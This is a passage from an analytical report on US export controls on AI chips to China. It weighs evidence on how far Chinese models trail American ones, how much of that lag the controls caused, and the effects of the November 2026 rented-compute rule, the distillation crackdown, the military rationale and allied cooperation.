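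Training dates would be better than release dates for judging chip controls, because a laboratory can use a model internally, including for its own research, long before customers see it. Developers rarely publish training dates. If American laboratories hold models back longer than Chinese ones do, the true lag is longer than the lag between releases, but Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

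### Price and the capacity to serve users

Chinese models are often far cheaper than American ones. AISI paid about $85 for one long attack on its simulated network with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimates that the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Older American flagships are easy to beat on price, however. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

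Chinese models' cost advantage also shrinks for the strongest models. In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in the Intelligence Index, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis. On a separate test of office work, K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5.

A Chinese model could equal an American one on every benchmark and still reach far fewer paying users, because benchmarks don't measure how many people a company can serve at once. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, and that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Foreign data centres can make up some of the difference by running Chinese models that anyone can download.

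### Open models and Chinese models

Several of the estimates above measure how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trail *closed* ones, which customers can use only through the developer. They do not compare Chinese models with American ones. These estimates include AISI's 4 to 7 months and the four months that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

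The gap between Chinese and American models is similar to the gap between open and closed models, because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. But Epoch AI has published different averages for the two gaps, seven months for China and three months for open models. American companies also release open models, which were often ahead of China's in 2023 and 2024. Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of September 2025, which scored as well on Epoch AI's index as any open Chinese model that year.

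If an American company released a very strong open model, the gap between open and closed models would close immediately, but China's lag would stay the same until a Chinese laboratory had learned from that model. AISI tracks open models to learn how long defenders have before anyone can run today's best hacking tools without safeguards, and for that purpose it hardly matters which country a model comes from.

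## How much of the delay the controls caused

Chinese models trail American ones by about six months. Nobody can measure how much of that delay the controls caused, because nobody can observe how far behind China would be without them. The lag shrank from 14 months in early 2024 to between three and eight months since mid-2025, while the rules were getting stricter. Critics can take this as a sign that the controls failed, but supporters can reply that Chinese laboratories would have caught up if they had had more chips.

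Suppose, as a simple model, that American laboratories' *effective compute*, meaning their computing power multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, grows tenfold a year. A Chinese laboratory with equally good methods and a third of the computing power would trail by 12 × log₁₀(3), or 5.7 months, which is close to the real lag. How much of that delay the controls caused depends on how much computing power the laboratory would have had without them.

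| Computing power without controls, compared with American laboratories | Lag without controls | Lag the controls caused |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 5.7 months | None |
| Half | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| Two-thirds | 2.1 months | 3.6 months |
| Equal | None | 5.7 months |

All four rows fit the same observed lag, so the lag alone cannot settle the argument.

### Other causes of the lag

Lack of money is the most plausible alternative explanation for the delay. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution think tank, told a House committee that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of compute because of both the controls and limited capital. The start-ups make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise funds, according to Hindustan Times.

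The large companies have less trouble paying. Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. A year earlier, Tencent said a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business. The unofficial price of H200s in mainland China roughly tripled in a year, which suggests buyers were short of chips rather than money, although Beijing's block on imports explains part of the rise.

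Chinese companies' late start explains more of their early lag than of their present one. OpenAI had spent years scaling up language models before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off a race among Chinese companies. By 2026 they had been competing for almost four years.

A shortage of talent is a less plausible explanation for the delay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a figure that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China. Many of them work abroad, however, so the figure overstates the talent available to Chinese laboratories.

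Beijing caused some of the shortage itself by keeping out the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese data centres have also wasted chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in badly run centres owned by state companies.

But the controls are partly responsible for several of these causes. Investors are less willing to fund a laboratory that cannot get chips, and an investor in Shanghai told Hindustan Times that engineers may move abroad for computing power. Beijing's distrust of American suppliers grew as Washington banned, approved and again banned the same products. Subtracting all these causes from the lag would therefore understate the effect of the controls.

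### Why an effect would be hard to see

Chinese companies have also softened the effect of the controls. They stockpiled chips before each rule took effect, and a chip bought in 2023 still works in 2026, so a rule's effect arrives years after its date. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up more than two-fifths of China's supply. Chinese laboratories have also learned from American models through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the lag is short, it may be because Chinese companies got around the controls, and strict enforcement could have a larger effect than the controls have had so far.

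The data on computing power are poor as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database of large AI clusters covers only 10% to 20% of China's total AI performance. It adds that Chinese owners may have grown more secretive to avoid American attention. Without knowing how much computing power each laboratory had, nobody can compare well-supplied laboratories with poorly supplied ones.

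### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans, not a lack of money. AI Frontiers reports that he has named access to chips as his greatest challenge more than once. Liang would gain if Washington lifted the bans, but admitting that a leading laboratory needed American chips did him no obvious good in a country whose government promotes self-reliance. His claim not to be short of money is less typical, because DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it.

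DeepSeek's technical reports only partly support him. The V3 report describes in detail how the company's engineers worked around the H800's slow links, which is good evidence that the restriction made extra work for them. It does not compare the training run with one on unrestricted chips, so it cannot show how much time they lost. DeepSeek also has an incentive to report using little computing power, because a low figure makes its engineers look clever and invites fewer questions about where the chips came from.

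Other developers have been more confident. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times, though Z.ai needs investors to believe this.

Moonshot said in July that its Kimi K3 model improved because of a new architecture, implicitly denying that it had copied American models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing K3. Both accounts can be true, because a laboratory needs chips to test an architecture and to train models with it.

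Chinese AI companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, because the actions cost them money. They have rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia and bought smuggled ones at a premium, without Nvidia's support. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. The companies' behaviour is strong evidence that the controls hinder them, but it does not show how many months of delay the controls caused.

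### Software and research before and after each rule

Statistical studies try to estimate what would have happened if there had been no controls by using a group that the controls did not affect. They subtract that group's change from the affected group's change over the same period, a method called *difference-in-differences*. It works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the controls.

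*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studies activity on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. It counts *forks*, the copies developers make of other people's projects to use or change them, in the weeks around four American policy events: the signing of the CHIPS Act in August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the rules of December 2024. It compares projects related to large language models with other projects, and activity it links to China with activity it links to the United States.

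Around these events, Chinese forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, and American forks by 0.012. Jin and colleagues conclude that the controls are associated with a shift in China toward open models, which companies can run and modify without depending on American suppliers.

The result has several weaknesses:

- **Location.** The authors assign forks to a country by the hour of the day. Everything up to the hour starting at 17:00 counts as Chinese, and the rest as American. If the hours are in universal time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" period lasts 18 hours and includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York.
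- **Timing.** DeepSeek released V3 about three and a half weeks after the December 2024 rules. The release alone could have sent Chinese developers to language-model projects.
- **Choice of events.** The CHIPS Act paid for factories in America and did not restrict the sale of any AI chip. The authors do report that the gap was widest around the export controls.
- **Outcome.** A fork is evidence of interest in a piece of software. It cannot tell us whether Chinese models became better or worse.

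Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to give models away. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of China's cheap, open models leads to improvements and then to further adoption. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Jin and colleagues also searched research papers for six topics that reduce the need for chips, such as compressing models and using less memory. China's output on these topics rose relative to America's after the 2022 controls. But they compared the number of contributions rather than the share of each country's AI research devoted to these topics. If Chinese contributions on model compression rose from 100 to 200 a quarter and American ones from 100 to 120, the measure would show a relative Chinese gain of 80, even if Chinese output on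 every other AI topic had also doubled. Since China's AI research as a whole was growing quickly, the rise is weak evidence that chip scarcity redirected research toward these topics.

The best test of the controls' effect would use the AI models' benchmark scores. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, uses them, and its summary reports that successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips "were followed by performance gains". Scores were rising everywhere, however, so gains would have followed almost any date. To show an effect, a study has to compare the Chinese gains with those of American laboratories over the same months.

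### Trade and patents

Trade data are better evidence on the first step, whether the controls reduced China's supply at all. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses monthly exports of 32 types of product from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares products that the United States restricted with products and destinations it did not, across four rounds of controls between June 2020 and November 2023.

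American chip exports to China fell by 21%, an effect the study equates to an export tax of 4% to 7%. That seems very small for a near-ban on the best AI chips, probably because of how exports are counted. The customs categories mix AI processors with ordinary chips that remained legal, and American export statistics miss most Nvidia chips because they are shipped from Asia. Taiwan, where TSMC makes those chips, was the only other economy in the study whose exports of chips and equipment to China fell.

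American sales of chipmaking machines to China showed no clear change, while exports from the other economies rose by an average of 66.2%, about $11.45 billion above the earlier annual level. The rise was 139% for the EU and 65% for Japan. This is better evidence of backfilling than the companies' published sales because the estimate uses a comparison group, though stockpiling before the allies' own controls would produce the same pattern. Either way, the period up to August 2024 was a poor test of what an effective cutoff of equipment would do.

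Studies of patents have reached different conclusions. *Technological Decoupling*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that Chinese companies on the Entity List later produced fewer patents. The loss came mainly from companies that had worked with American partners, and the more innovative companies lost less. However, Bonnet and colleagues cite research in which targeted Chinese companies that relied on American imports became more innovative. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 chip companies that raised their research spending and patent filings after the controls.

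The studies conflict partly because a rise in patents can be a sign of damage as easily as of strength. A company that loses its American supplier may have to develop its own version of something it used to buy. Its research budget and patents then go up, even though its product is no better than before. The studies also cover many kinds of companies, and none of them measures AI models.

For chipmaking, SMIC's history offers a more direct comparison than patents do. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. With more such machines and state money, it argues, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The blocked sale is a fact, but the second-place ranking is a guess, and a generous one, because Samsung and Intel have both struggled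 to make leading-edge chips with all the EUV machines they wanted. Still, SMIC would very likely be making far more AI chips now if it had EUV machines.

AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed" the improvement of Chinese models, because benchmark scores were close. That was a fair reading of the scores, but it covers a period when Chinese laboratories were still using legally bought H800s and could rent newer chips abroad.

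### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power comes closer to an experiment. It threatens one large source of supply from a known date, and a scandal at Nvidia influenced the timing more than anything a Chinese laboratory had done. If the controls matter, the laboratories that rent the most should slow down the most. Early reports are consistent with this.

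| Company | Reported effect | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | The next generation of its Hunyuan model will take longer | Its president, on an earnings call |
| Alibaba | May reduce its long-term target for data centres | Its chief executive, after the rule |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 may slip from November 2026 to early 2027 or later | An anonymous person |
| Moonshot | The gap between major models may grow from six months to a year or more | An anonymous person |
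| ByteDance | Bankers paused a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre meant to serve it | Press reports |

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. 卫夕指北 (2026) reports in *小微日活3000万*, a commentary on the call, that the company left some prepaid contracts for computing power. Tencent expected no loss of cloud revenue because the services behind it can run on Chinese chips, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Tencent therefore reported a delay in training models but none in running finished ones, which fits the technical difference between the two.

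Lau had reasons to make both statements. Tencent's revenue had just missed forecasts, and it is convenient to blame a late model on a rule that hurts every competitor. Investors also want to hear that sales are safe. But a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors, so these statements are more reliable than anonymous ones. Lau also said that the domestic supply chain would catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

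Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects the company's shortage of computing power to worsen over the next two years, Hindustan Times reports. He has said that Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Alibaba designs those chips, so the claim also promotes its own products.

Moonshot is the clearest case, because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, reports that one person told Reuters the company could not replace its foreign capacity with capacity in China and that Kimi K4 might slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot released its last three major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so K4 would normally arrive in January 2027. The delay would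 be about half a year, but this assumes that Moonshot loses all its foreign capacity, and it has been looking for more in Europe.

Even a delay of that size would add less than six months to China's lag. A laboratory's newest model is on average half a release interval old, so doubling the interval from six months to twelve would add three months to the model's average age. China's lag also depends on its best model from any company, and DeepSeek or Alibaba could release a stronger one while Moonshot waits.

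Chinese companies have also started to shift their spending. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Financial Times, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent still expects to keep capital spending near its present peak through 2027, so it seems to be redirecting money rather than saving it. Much of that money will go to Chinese chips. The bank UBS thinks Chinese suppliers could provide nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

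SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity and DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst at Maybank quoted in The Straits Times. This makes DeepSeek and Z.ai a poor control group for Moonshot, even though they have worked with Huawei and depend less on foreign data centres. If Moonshot and Tencent now join the queue for Huawei's chips, the rule will slow DeepSeek as well.

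Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that the rule caused the delay. Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so most existing capacity was still available when these reports appeared. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and a rule that BIS announced on 16 November can hardly have caused it to miss that date.

### Distillation and the other crackdown

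Reuters' source gave a different reason for part of Z.ai's delay, saying that American companies had become better at preventing distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers (with the reasoning behind them, if the model reveals it), and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets the developer skip much of the research and trial and error that went into making the stronger model's answers good.

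In September 2026 Anthropic counted almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were used for distillation, according to The Business Times. It named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the Chinese companies responsible. OpenAI has accused people connected with Moonshot of the same practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their defences. One person told Reuters that this had slowed Moonshot, which had turned to models from Google and Meta for training data.

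The American companies that accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training on their models' answers, also compete with them, and counting exchanges does not establish how much ability a model gained. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries' policies, objects that American companies give distillation most of the credit for Chinese models while their own figures, at least for DeepSeek, show very modest access. Independent evidence of distillation comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and job advertisements, which found that Chinese developers do train on American models' answers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

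Distillation seems to help mainly with post-training. If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 400 billion tokens. That is under 3% of a pre-training set of 15 trillion tokens, too little to replace it, but it would be a very large supply for post-training, which uses far less data.

Chan makes the same distinction. He told Voice of America, Lin reports, that the crackdown on distillation would be felt sooner, in the post-training that produces intermediate releases, while limits on rented chips would affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Later researchers could test this. If updates to existing models slow first, including at laboratories that rent little computing power abroad, the crackdown is the more likely cause, but if updates continue and flagship models are late, the limits on rented chips are more likely.

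The effects of the chip shortage and the loss of distillation will be hard to separate completely. Moonshot and Alibaba, two of the companies that Anthropic named, are also the most dependent on foreign data centres, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin. Distillation also saves computing power, because a laboratory that can copy good answers needs fewer experiments to find them. Losing it makes any chip shortage worse, so some of the delay comes from both causes together.

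### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Some critics argue that the controls made Chinese AI better. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggested that the rules might be accelerating China's progress, because engineers with fewer chips had to find cleverer methods. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, had earlier pointed to Tencent, which trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s that were legal to buy, as part of a wider gain in efficiency that was eroding the American advantage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to synthetic data and better use of memory rather than to the most advanced chips.

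The same efficiency methods would have achieved more on more chips. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency does the work of 20,000 chips with 10,000, and would do the work of 60,000 with 30,000. Scarcity leaves a laboratory better off only if it would never have found the methods otherwise and they more than make up for the missing chips.

The efficiency gain needed to offset a control depends on how strict the control is. The H800's slow links might lengthen a training run by 25%, so engineers who found an extra 25% of efficiency because of them would have made up the loss, and any larger gain would have left them better off than without the control. That is quite possible for V3. A laboratory limited to a third of the chips it would have bought has to triple its efficiency, on top of any improvement it would have made anyway. The argument that efficiency gains offset the controls is therefore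 strongest for the weakest control the United States has imposed, and gets weaker as the controls tighten.

Companies also have reason to look for better methods without being forced to, because these save money whether chips are scarce or plentiful. American laboratories with far more chips look for them constantly. If Dario Amodei is right that V3 was roughly on the industry's trend, scarcity explains little of its efficiency. The critics' best answer is that research also benefits companies that did not pay for it, so a single laboratory with plenty of chips may not bother to look for a saving that its rivals will copy. If scarcity makes every Chinese laboratory look, and they publish what they find, the whole industry could end up more efficient than if each had bought more hardware. But American laboratories read the same papers, and can apply the methods to many more chips.

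Much of the evidence for the efficiency argument also comes from chips that the rules allowed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that slow updates to the rules left time to stockpile these chips. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a House committee that there was some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but that developers still needed huge numbers of advanced chips.

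The laboratories seem to agree with him. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large, but it is still trying to train a 3-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot attributes K3 to a better architecture, but until the November rule it was ready to spend $150 million on access to Blackwell chips.

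## What a delay is worth

If the controls hold Chinese AI back by two to four months, the value of that delay depends on what China's armed forces would have done with better AI and on how American laboratories use their lead. The United States has to weigh that value against lost sales, strained alliances and the risk of Chinese retaliation.

### Keeping chips from China's armed forces

American officials have justified the controls mainly on military grounds. An AFP report carried by Teleamazonas, *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026), describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI, especially for military use, and keeping American AI companies ahead. Both parties in Congress accept the military reason. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said she had not met an American who would let China's military use American AI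 against the United States, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). China's foreign ministry replies that Washington keeps stretching the definition of national security to hold back Chinese industry, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

The military argument works only if AI matters in war, China's forces need American chips for it, and the controls keep them from getting those chips.

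David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, argued for the first premise before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cites Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of their 2025 war, and Ukraine's drone attack on strategic aircraft, launched from deep inside Russia. He calls this "personalized warfare", in which intelligence analysis lets an army pick out individual targets. Both operations show the value of precise information in war, but Feith does not say how much computing power either used.

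There is good evidence that Chinese military buyers want Nvidia's chips. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) mentions a report of hundreds of attempts by Chinese military entities to get them. Feith cites a Reuters report that Supermicro's customers included two universities close to China's armed forces, both already on the Entity List.

Documented Chinese purchases of restricted chips are small. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports 56 of them in procurement contracts, enough to fill seven standard servers. A state-owned communications institute bought four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a design institute owned by China's state shipbuilder, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS argues that academic buyers obscure ties to the military, but the stated purposes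 are civilian, and several of the ties are indirect. The count is a minimum, because these contracts are public and the military is unlikely to publish its most sensitive purchases.

The second premise is weaker, because many weapons need very little computing power. Suppose a drone recognises targets with a small neural network that takes 10 billion operations per image, and its camera supplies 30 images a second. The drone needs 0.3 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 2.4. The lowest limit in the American rules is 1,600. Missiles and radars mostly use older chips, which Chinese factories make in volume. China's forces can also download the country's best open models and run them on Huawei's processors. The consultant Paul Triolo argues that Chinese chips now meet the military's needs, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

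A government short of chips can also supply its military first. If China's forces took 5% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, they would have the computing power of 44,000 H100s, leaving less for Alibaba and Tencent. The controls therefore hurt Chinese companies well before they hurt the Chinese military.

The military case for the controls is stronger for work that needs a lot of computing power or the best models, such as simulating weapons, sifting intercepted communications and finding flaws in software. Feith cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyber operations. A military that wants to search thousands of programs for flaws has to run thousands of copies of a model, so the number of chips it has limits how fast it can work. The value of the controls here depends on how far China's best models trail and how much can happen before they catch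 up.

### How much a few months buy

Jake Sullivan, who announced the aim of the largest possible lead in 2022, returned to the subject with Tal Feldman in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. They argued that the right chip policy depends on whether AI progress will speed up or level off. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) summarises their case for strict controls, which rests on three premises:

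1. AI is heading toward *superintelligence*, meaning systems that substantially outperform people at every kind of mental work.
2. A country that gets there second cannot quickly copy the first.
3. China is racing at full speed.

If all three are true, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

A delay of a few months might matter if AI models improve quickly. Suppose the length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A model six months behind can then do tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. At nine months the factor is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. If the best American model could complete a 16-hour task, a Chinese model six months behind could complete one of a little under six hours.

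Only the part of the lag that the controls cause counts as their effect. The table uses three possible delays from the earlier comparison, which assume that without the controls a Chinese laboratory would have had half, two-thirds or all of an American laboratory's computing power. For each delay, it shows how many times longer the American model's tasks would be as a result.

| Delay the controls cause | If task length doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
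|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 5.7 months | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |

A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful, because people can often split a long job into shorter ones. A delay is worth most when something important happens during it. Suppose an American model learns to find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations, and the operators need five months to repair them. If a Chinese model with the same ability appears after six months, the operators finish in time. If the controls caused 2.1 months of that lag, the Chinese model would have appeared after 3.9 months without them, leaving the power stations exposed for about five weeks. If the repairs took one month or two years, the same delay would make little difference.

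In February 2026 Brookings said that strict controls might make sense if superintelligence were near, but argued that it was not. It wrote that the scaling of AI models "seems to have hit a wall", and that the models had become so alike that customers chose between them on price and ease of use. On that view, strict controls would shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and protect a lead that matters little.

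Evidence since February suggests that AI progress has not levelled off. The best score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising at its earlier pace, and American models made a large jump in hacking ability in April. If progress had levelled off, Chinese models should have caught up with American ones, but the gap in index points is wider than it was in 2024. Fast progress makes each month of delay worth more than Brookings assumed, although it doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, and nobody has a reliable way to tell.

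The second and third premises also have problems. Since mid-2025, Chinese laboratories have matched new American models within about three to eight months, partly by training on those models' answers. Copying could become harder if the leading models began to speed up their own developers' research.

Beijing does not act as if the next few months were decisive. Brookings suggested in June that Chinese officials regard the American lead in models as temporary and care more about spreading adequate AI through the economy. Beijing has also left some 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, which a government in an all-out race to superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

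The controls still have value because a country that wants AI in every factory needs many chips to run it. A shortage of computing power would limit how many businesses China's AI companies can serve, even if Brookings is right that a few months' lag in benchmark scores matters little to a business. In that case, the controls give the United States a larger share of AI use rather than a lead in ability.

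The timing of any breakthrough also matters because the controls are likely to become less effective as Chinese chipmaking grows. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee said the AI Diffusion Rule appeared "optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years", according to Brookings. A breakthrough in 2029 would come while China is still short of chips, but by 2040 China may have its own supply, and American companies would have spent years out of the Chinese market.

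### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Nvidia argues that Chinese companies that buy its chips train their engineers on CUDA and build their products around it, so they have less reason to pay for Huawei's weaker alternative, and Huawei earns less and improves more slowly. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with corporate donors, similarly argues that every customer who has to leave American platforms helps finance a competing one. He says Huawei's executives have openly acknowledged that American policy contributed to this shift.

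The restrictions have cost Nvidia sales in China, but the loss is small for a company of its size. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in China in 2024, according to Brookings. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its licensed sales there were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A full year at that rate would be below the 2024 figure. But Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, up 103% from a year earlier.

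Nvidia could lose the Chinese market and still double its revenue because demand for its chips has exceeded supply. Factories, packaging plants and memory makers have struggled to keep up, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). If Nvidia cannot ship a chip to Shanghai but can sell it to a data centre in Texas, it loses a customer but hardly any money. Losing China would cost Nvidia more if supply caught up with demand.

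Washington is also no longer the main obstacle to the chip sales it permits. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the Trump administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would bring in about $22 billion, nine times Nvidia's licensed sales in the October quarter. Much of the difference comes from Beijing's refusal to let the chips in. Washington is responsible for the loss of Blackwell sales. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia asked to sell those chips to China and the administration never agreed.

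Supporters of the controls reply that China would seek independence whatever the United States did. Feith lists industries, including high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones, that China came to dominate or learned to supply for itself without comparable American export controls. He concludes that selling chips to China would subsidise its own chip industry rather than prevent China from building one.

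Brookings gives another example, although it blames American policy for the loss of the chip market. In the early 2000s China refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments so that its own network, UnionPay, could grow. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in mid-2026.

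Beijing had wanted its own chips since at least 2014, but Chinese companies still bought about 90% of their AI chips from Nvidia until the controls arrived. Companies would not accept worse products just because the government wanted them to. Washington's bans gave them a reason to, and its reversals gave Chinese officials an argument for shutting out American chips. Uninterrupted sales would therefore probably have slowed Huawei. Triolo writes that large H200 purchases today "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives", and he gives that as a reason for China not to approve them. The effect Nvidia points to is real, but Beijing understands it too and can prevent it.

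Dependence would also be hard for Washington to use. Its value in a dispute is the threat to cut off supply, but once Washington carries out that threat, customers start looking for another supplier, as China did after the H20 ban of 2025.

Feith also objects to the measure of success. He argues that the United States should want its cloud services, models and applications to lead worldwide, and that chips sold to China could help Chinese companies compete with them in other countries. This objection applies most to Alibaba and Tencent, which sell cloud services abroad, and least to a Chinese carmaker that would use the chips in its own factory.

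Jensen Huang, the chief advocate of the sales, has softened his position since the scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He told senators on 3 December that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia now says it trusts the government to decide which chips may go to restricted countries and how many, Teleamazonas reports. The scandal has no bearing on whether the dependence argument is correct, but because of it the argument has lost its most influential supporter in Washington.

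### Pressing allies

The United States cannot impose the delay alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that China needs. Feith considers the block on sales of EUV machines to China since 2019 the policy's clearest success, which Washington achieved by persuading the Dutch government. He sees continued Dutch and Japanese sales of other tools as the policy's central gap and supports the MATCH Act to close it.

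The United States loses some goodwill with each such demand, as the Dutch campaign against the act shows, and Japan has also had to endure Chinese threats. Chatham House thinks the reversals do particular harm because companies and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan their investments years ahead, while the White House loosens controls and Congress tries to tighten them. It suggests that American partners are expanding their national AI programmes partly in response to this uncertainty.

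Countries that are not close allies could turn to Chinese chips instead, as Lee warned about the AI Diffusion Rule. Brookings thinks further controls on third countries would mainly isolate American companies. For now China has few chips to offer them. Huawei produces a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia and cannot supply all the Chinese companies that want its chips. A government in Southeast Asia that rejected American terms would therefore have trouble finding a replacement, though this would become easier if Chinese output grew.

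### Retaliation through minerals

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the Biden administration's expanding chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The three materials are used in chips, satellites and military equipment. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium and mines 36% of its antimony. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in South Korea.

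Beijing's threat to retaliate has already weakened the chip controls. In 2025 the Commerce Department introduced the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one. Feith reports that the administration shelved the rule after the threat, so a restricted company can again buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. The policy's drawbacks therefore include the rules Washington chooses not to enforce, as well as any shortage of gallium.

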